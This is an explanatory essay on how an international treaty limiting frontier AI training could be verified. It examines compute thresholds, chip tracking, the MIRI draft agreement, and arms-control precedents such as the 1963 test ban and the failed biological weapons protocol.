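# Verifying an International AI Treaty, and the Incremental Alternatives

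## What a frontier AI treaty would have to verify

A frontier AI treaty is a proposed agreement under which the main AI powers would limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party is keeping an agreed rule. Rival states would want verification because a state that held back while the others secretly continued would fall behind and get nothing in return.

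*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares states that cannot check on one another to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating, though both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. It cites the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic arms control deals and eventually made possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

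### One rule, taken apart

Suppose an AI treaty had a single rule, which banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. The training compute is the total number of operations this takes, which engineers can estimate from the size of the model and the amount of data. Developers train models on AI chips, processors that perform many of these operations at once. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, which supply the power and cooling the chips need.

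If a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an inspector could not observe compliance directly. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats this as a general problem in which a goal has to be turned into concrete claims that somebody can check. This hypothetical ban breaks down into at least four such claims.

Inspectors need to know where the AI chips are. Each state would give the others a list of its chips, called declared chips, and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors could then visit the data centres and count the chips. This part of verification looks most like older arms control, because chips are physical objects with a location.

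The inspector also needs to know what the chips are running, because the rule applies only to training. A data centre may be training a new model or using a finished one to answer questions from millions of people. A person standing in the same room as a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025).

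An inspector would also have to verify how much computation went into a model. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months for a developer with 30,000 chips and more than two and a half years for one with 3,000. Counting a state's chips therefore lets the inspector estimate the soonest it could break the rule, but not whether it has done so. To determine that, the inspector needs a record of how the chips were used over time and has to add up all the work that went into the same model, including work in different buildings.

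Last, the inspector has to check whether the declaration is complete. Even a flawless inspection of every declared building can't settle this, because there may be other buildings and chips that nobody has listed. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as satellite images, intelligence or chip makers' sales records, and it can make a hidden stock less likely but can't rule one out.

The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Negotiators could instead choose a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which a rule applies, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Checking it would take evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, so inspectors would need access to the model and an agreed way of testing it. They could not rely on examining its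 inner workings, because the methods for understanding those of frontier models are still too weak to verify them to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN. A treaty might also regulate how developers work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways open to verification and independent audit.

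### From a rule to a response

An AI treaty involves four different jobs, which are easy to confuse in debates. Negotiators set a rule. Inspectors and intelligence agencies gather evidence on whether a party keeps it. Somebody judges that evidence. If they conclude that the party broke the rule, governments have to respond.

Unclear wording in a treaty can make compliance impossible to judge. Suppose the treaty sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per training run, and a developer trains a model up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and later trains it further until the total passes 10^26. If the treaty does not specify whether that is one run or two, inspectors will be unable to determine whether the developer complied, even with an accurate record of the training.

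Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show it is complying the Prover, and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. In most AI treaties each party would play both roles. A Verifier can do some of the work alone, using satellites and intelligence, which arms control negotiators call national technical means. These reveal another state's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but they do not reliably reveal what the chips compute. Learning that requires the Prover's cooperation, and the access that would demonstrate compliance may also expose commercial or military secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even the location and capacity of data centres can reveal strategically valuable information.

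Judging whether a state has broken the treaty is a separate task, because evidence is often ambiguous. A satellite might pick up a large new building with a heavy power supply that the state has not declared. It could be a secret AI data centre, a factory, or a data centre full of ordinary servers. The other parties have to decide how sure they must be before accusing the state, and whether each of them judges for itself or a joint body judges for them all.

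Proving a breach does not stop a training run. The other parties might demand an explanation, cut off the supply of chips, or leave the treaty and resume their own work, but all of this takes time. Before they act, a state might achieve breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit. People who doubt that a treaty would work may doubt different parts of the process, and a better method of counting chips will not reassure someone who doubts enforcement.

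### Why most proposals start from compute

The main inputs to a frontier model are computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Most verification proposals focus on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for this, three of which matter most.

Training a frontier model requires a great deal of compute, and the amount that developers use has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is detectable, because that many chips fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. It is also excludable, meaning that a government or supplier can keep it from someone. This ties verification to enforcement, because whoever controls the chips can withhold them from a state that breaks the rule. The board adds that compute is quantifiable and controlled by a few actors. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

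Data and algorithms are much harder to watch. An algorithm may be a few pages of text, or an idea in an engineer's head. Anyone with access to a dataset can copy it, and an inventory would show nothing missing. Once either has spread, a supplier cannot recall it.

Governments worry about what models can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, two of which bear on the imagined rule. They assume that better algorithms may drastically raise what a developer can get from a given amount of compute, and that developers will be able to spread training across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If both are right, a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow stronger models over time, and inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

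The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some checks possible today or in the near future, including checks on how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is divided between training and other uses. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about rules for what happens inside data centres, which they rate as unverifiable if states adopted them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The two assessments differ less than they appear to, because counting and locating chips is the easier part, and the board itself says that checks between geopolitical rivals would need hardware that can detect and respond to tampering. The board reports that optimists expect this hardware to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists expect "total impossibility".

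### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Parties must adopt laws or other measures to keep the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, a party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Parties must also have arrangements for identifying and reducing risks, with testing before first use where appropriate, and must consider whether to ban particular uses.

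The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier training run is development of this kind, so the imagined 10^26 FLOP rule would regulate an activity that the convention mostly leaves alone. The convention contains no compute or capability threshold, and the Council of Europe describes it as an instrument that "does not regulate technology".

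The convention also does not provide for one state to inspect another. Each party designates its own oversight body and reports on its own measures to a conference of all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified.

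The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussion, but neither can set limits. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American representative called the panel and the forum a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies for fear of politicising its evidence. According to the panel, the United States has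 roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, so verifying a deal between those two countries alone would cover most of that computing power.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN member states. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate provides for no later sessions.

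AI summits have multiplied. India hosted one in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, heads of government had lunch with AI executives, and their talks on AI dealt mainly with child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, have been gathering partners separately. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with no Western members. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit. None of the outcomes that Tanner and colleagues describe limits frontier training. The two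 governments still discuss AI safety, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

### Three positions

People who want international rules for frontier AI disagree about what states should attempt next. Some think states can verify a comprehensive treaty that binds all the main AI powers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Others think nobody can yet verify such a treaty well enough for rivals to rely on it for their security. A third group wants willing states to start with partial agreements on common thresholds, evaluation standards and incident reporting, without waiting for all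 the main powers.

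## The case that a comprehensive treaty can be verified

People who think states can verify a comprehensive treaty argue that governments could begin with inspectors, cameras and intelligence agencies, and bring in better tools later. They rarely claim that the technology is ready now. The most detailed version of this case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025), a draft of fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades.

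### The draft agreement, article by article

Under Article I, each party agrees not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Nobody knows when further progress would produce it, so the ban also covers work that materially advances towards it. Article II sets the numerical limits and adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond them is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove what a developer intended.

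Article III sets up the coalition. The United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can admit others. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, maintains the technical definitions and coordinates inspections. It passes everything it learns to both countries, and each also runs its own verification with its intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on this.

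Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already exist when the agreement starts. Governments can't stop people using the many existing models that developers have released for anyone to download, but they can stop large modifications. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it in advance and submit all the code and data, with an estimate of the total computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list and approve the run in writing. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission, and the technical body may allow larger ones for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology.

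Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. Each party has 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Private owners keep their chips. A company with a large data centre could leave its chips there under monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

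The figure of 16 H100s fits the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second test based on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, also counts. This makes it harder to spread a secret training run across many small sites.

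Under Article VI, inspectors monitor chip factories so that they can track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. Under Article VII, inspectors continuously check what the declared chips are doing. If no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.

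Limits on chips would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. Article IX suggests checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

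Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also allows challenge inspections, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its two founding members are the states with the most advanced AI. As the draft stands, either could block an inspection on its own territory.

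Under Article XI, a state accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII allows any party with credible evidence to use cyber or military force, as a last resort, to stop the development of superintelligence. This article applies to both members and non-members. The Council reviews such an action but does not have to authorise it first, so a Council veto would not protect a cheating state from attack.

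The last three articles cover updates to the agreement and withdrawal from it. The technical body can test models trained within the limits to see how capable models trained with a given amount of computation have become. It can then propose new thresholds, which either Council member can veto. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's Director-General can change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Amending the articles themselves requires consensus in the Council, and all parties meet for a review every three years. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

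### Why the limits sit below existing models

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the institute's researchers do not believe the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but set the limit below them because they don't know where the danger begins.

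MIRI would rather limit what models can do directly, but developers find that out only after training a model, when it may be impossible to contain. A treaty can limit training compute in advance, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Developers can use small experiments to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but it is hard to infer the model's real abilities from that score. The forecast also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, though both have been improving rapidly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the sensible response is to brake.

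Another reason for a strict limit is that the institute imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it was drafted. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had previously needed 9 × 10^24. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so a limit that looks strict when drafted might not keep models below the 2025 frontier by the time it took effect.

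Earlier treaties have set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Those states could count what they were giving up, whereas the AI limit is based on a guess about future models.

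Low limits also make verification harder, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this consideration little weight, and concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

### Two other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers train large models if they meet certain conditions. The earlier proposals it reviews set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The network would also revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it.

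Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test a model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. The developer would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable. If they decided it was not, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

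Inspectors would still have to look for unreported training runs, but this treaty would also depend on the quality of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations cannot currently certify that a model is safe. The institutes would also need to recognise one another's results, because some tests require security clearance and may be possible only in the developer's own country. When the paper was written, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that shared the functions of one.

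The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A in July 2026 as a detailed scenario. Its *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 to work on safety before building superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the group rejects a permanent pause, which it calls Plan S.

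Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would verify what they did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, makes the case for this in Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He argues that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. By his account, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, and anyone running a secret project on smuggled chips would fall behind the projects run openly.

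Plan A also proposes ways to make the agreement reversible. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or both could build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new computing power without starting a war. Scher and colleagues discuss similar measures but leave them out of their draft, which relies on lighter forms of deterrence.

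The MIRI draft and Plan A differ most in how far they let AI advance. Scher and colleagues want to stop before models can do dangerous work such as automating AI research, because after that inspectors would have to check what people use models for as well as what they train. Plan A would allow models at the level of top human experts, which would probably be past that point. If so, it would need more intrusive checks than a freeze at the 2025 level.

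### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Ideally, AI chips would have secure built-in features that let an inspector check their work remotely. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, think these features would take two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with constant access to data centres, who could, for example, make sure that only slow cables connected the chips. With the methods of 2025, slow cables are enough to run a finished model but not to train a large one. If this proved insufficient, the owner could still switch the chips off.

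All three designs rely on some version of the argument that a government can use physical access to verify what it can't yet verify remotely, or stop the activity altogether, if it will accept the expense, the exposure of secrets and the lost use of its chips. Scholefield and colleagues rate built-in chip features as the least feasible method of verification, and customs and financial records as the most feasible. Plan A assumes new hardware, though it is cheap by the industry's standards.

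Other industries already accept permanent inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites worldwide with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that states can adopt these measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

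Supporters conclude that the main obstacle to verification is a lack of political will. In a post on secret projects, MIRI describes verification as "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility, at least for now". Supporters argue that leaders would accept invasive inspections, and spend billions of dollars improving them, if they believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

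Harack and colleagues partly support this view. They find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need large investments. To verify rules for data centres, states could install special-purpose devices in them and build a separate data centre, which both sides have checked and trust, to analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. They expect this to take a few years of serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions about algorithms and about training spread across many sites. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, where detailed rules would face severe political obstacles.

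This is more cautious than Scher and colleagues' claim that their draft would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. Part of the difference probably comes from how much disruption each assumes states would accept, since a state can verify far more if it is willing to shut down every chip it cannot check.

MIRI suggests that political will might come from a crisis or near miss, public pressure, or leaders who take the danger more seriously. It does not expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately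 pace" automated AI development. That is a smaller step than asking for a treaty. Others reject the premise altogether, and Semafor reports that supporters of faster development have criticised Plan A for its view of the danger.

### What the position has to assume

The MIRI draft can succeed only if its thresholds are low enough, which MIRI calls a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that secret research after that date will not lower the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP.

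Inspectors also have to find nearly all the chips. MIRI guesses that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but hopes that this is too few to be a major concern and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. But at the speed used to set the 16-chip limit, 10,000 H100s in a single network would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Inspectors would therefore have to stop a cheating state from bringing its hidden chips together, or detect the training run quickly.

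For the treaty to work, its members must be able to contain states that don't join. In a separate post, MIRI argues that a coalition could do this if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members would also have to accept losses. In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and everyone would forgo some of the benefits of better AI.

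The restrictions on research are the least developed part of the plan. MIRI says it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict, or a settled way to check compliance. Controlling chips would not be enough, because early evidence suggests that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI hopes instead to monitor the most important researchers. It guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

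That estimate assumes humans do the research. In November 2025, MIRI believed that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, and warned that verification would become harder once they were. By December 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading developers. As research depends less on a few hundred people, inspectors would learn less by watching them, so governments would need to find the political will soon.

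## The case that a comprehensive treaty cannot be verified well enough

The sceptics' best argument is that proving compliance may force a state to reveal so much that it would be safer without the treaty. This could be true even if inspectors were competent and most states kept their word. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states build weapons when agreed limits would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always let its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections because of what else the rival would see.

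### Too little openness or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build a new weapon and another wants to prevent it. The first state can try to arm at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. A deal rewards the first state for not arming, and it will hold only if the state expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

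δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total benefit of a deal, which is the most the other state could offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight states give to the future. The cheater loses the reward if its attempt to get the weapon succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the other state notices.

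Suppose that S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and δ is close to 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the other state must detect about 22% of failed attempts to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 20%, it must detect about 63%. The more easily a state can cheat, the more open it has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum openness needed to deter cheating the transparency requirement.

Openness also has a maximum, called the security requirement. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. If the minimum level of openness is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

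If the model had no security requirement, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than if it had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of history. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a precedent for deep cuts, needed no inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. The same powers failed to limit military aircraft, which civilian factories could quickly switch to making. Such limits would have needed inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

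In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq, although his government had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the inspectors wanted to search his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is an exception. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that their own side could not accept them. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would identify any banned missiles leaving the site but would not reveal the design of the others. Three periods are a small sample, though Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending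 over two centuries.

### What an inspector would learn in a data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is most dangerous when the item being limited is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian goods, or close to other secrets. Large data centres are easy to find and slow to build, which reduces the danger. But Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

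Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. The information an inspector needs to check these declarations could show a rival how fast the inspected country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading developer organises its research.

A data centre may also hold model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector with too much access could therefore leave with a frontier model, whereas a nuclear inspector does not leave with a warhead. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would also see developers' code and data. Supporters might argue that training secrets lose their value while the treaty stops anyone from using them, but a state that had stolen them would be better placed if the treaty collapsed.

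Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem. Daley warns that AI could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and data on power use and hiring to work out a developer's schedule, and that a rival could store the records and analyse them again once it has better systems. A state that fears this will hand over less. The other side will then be less sure of compliance, and the treaty's opponents there will demand more access, which will give the first state more to fear.

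As a partial remedy, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile government.

### The 1963 test-ban talks

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). But instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody might have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The experts did not settle how an international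 body would decide when a visit was necessary.

The governments then argued for years about the number of visits. In the early 1960s the United States typically asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, and in late 1961 they withdrew even that offer.

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet minister, without an interpreter, and insisted that he had said eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven in early 1963, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work.

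On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out any inspections. According to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, he compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Ten days later the negotiators finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which the Americans had insisted on inspections.

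Khrushchev had the kind of motive that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1962, the American ambassador in Moscow reported that Khrushchev feared inspectors would locate his missiles but probably cared more about hiding his country's "relative weakness", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered this weakness. His suspicion of inspections had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen them partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

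Scientific evidence did not settle how many inspections would be enough for a nuclear test ban. New American data, which turned out to be wrong, suggested that the Geneva experts had underestimated how hard it was to identify underground tests. Opponents of a ban imagined elaborate ways to cheat. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled military officials arguing that the Soviets could test weapons behind the moon.

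The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it also reduced public pressure for a full ban, and underground testing continued for three more decades. In 1996, governments completed a comprehensive treaty that provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, it is still not in force because it needs ratification by nine more states, including the United States, Russia and China.

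Negotiators might rescue an AI treaty by leaving out whatever needs the most intrusive inspection, as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. Their task would be harder in one respect. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, so inspectors were needed only for doubtful cases, whereas a training run sends out no comparable signal. But a large run lasts for weeks or months in a building that satellites can find, so an inspector could be there during it.

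### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no standing verification system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. From 1995, member states negotiated a protocol under which they would declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to expose cheating and would put defence and business secrets at risk.

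In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the Americans were complaining that the draft failed both requirements. Daley blames disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, and argues that the technology made them harder to resolve. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compares technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and how deeply they are built into the civilian economy. A missile silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building it is in may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

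Daley places frontier computing between the missile site and the fermenter. A training run on thousands of chips is a large industrial operation, somewhat like a missile site. A small experiment is closer to the fermenter, because it could be part of a medical project or an attempt to build a more powerful model. But the comparison with biology makes AI look harder to control than it is. Laboratories around the world can grow microbes, whereas the United States and China hold most of the computing power and could start an agreement without waiting for every other country to consent.

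### Research leaves few traces

The MIRI draft also restricts research, so that better methods do not make its chip limits obsolete. Sceptics object that research gives inspectors much less to find than a data centre does.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two major models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

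Several facts make the task less hopeless. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. Most people also obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

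Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban. Eight target secret projects, twelve monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. He says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, including public statements by leaders that secret AI projects are a serious offence.

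He acknowledges that some verification methods are weak. An organisation could have at least five employees sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but this would not stop a highly competent cheat. Lie detectors are unreliable and could at most prompt further investigation. Registering research plans in advance would mainly prevent accidental violations, and it is hard to predict where research will lead. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but the tests are unreliable and can't cover models the inspectors don't know about. A treaty could also require chips to run only approved models, but similar controls on digital films and music have a poor record.

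Scher's main hope for finding secret projects is intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. One model for rewarding informants is the US financial regulator, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. International search powers have a less encouraging history. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no state has ever done so.

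For declared organisations, Scher favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI systems to do. He also suggests checking every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A team might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large data centre to train a model with it. Reviewers there could catch the team by comparing its code with methods known when the treaty began.

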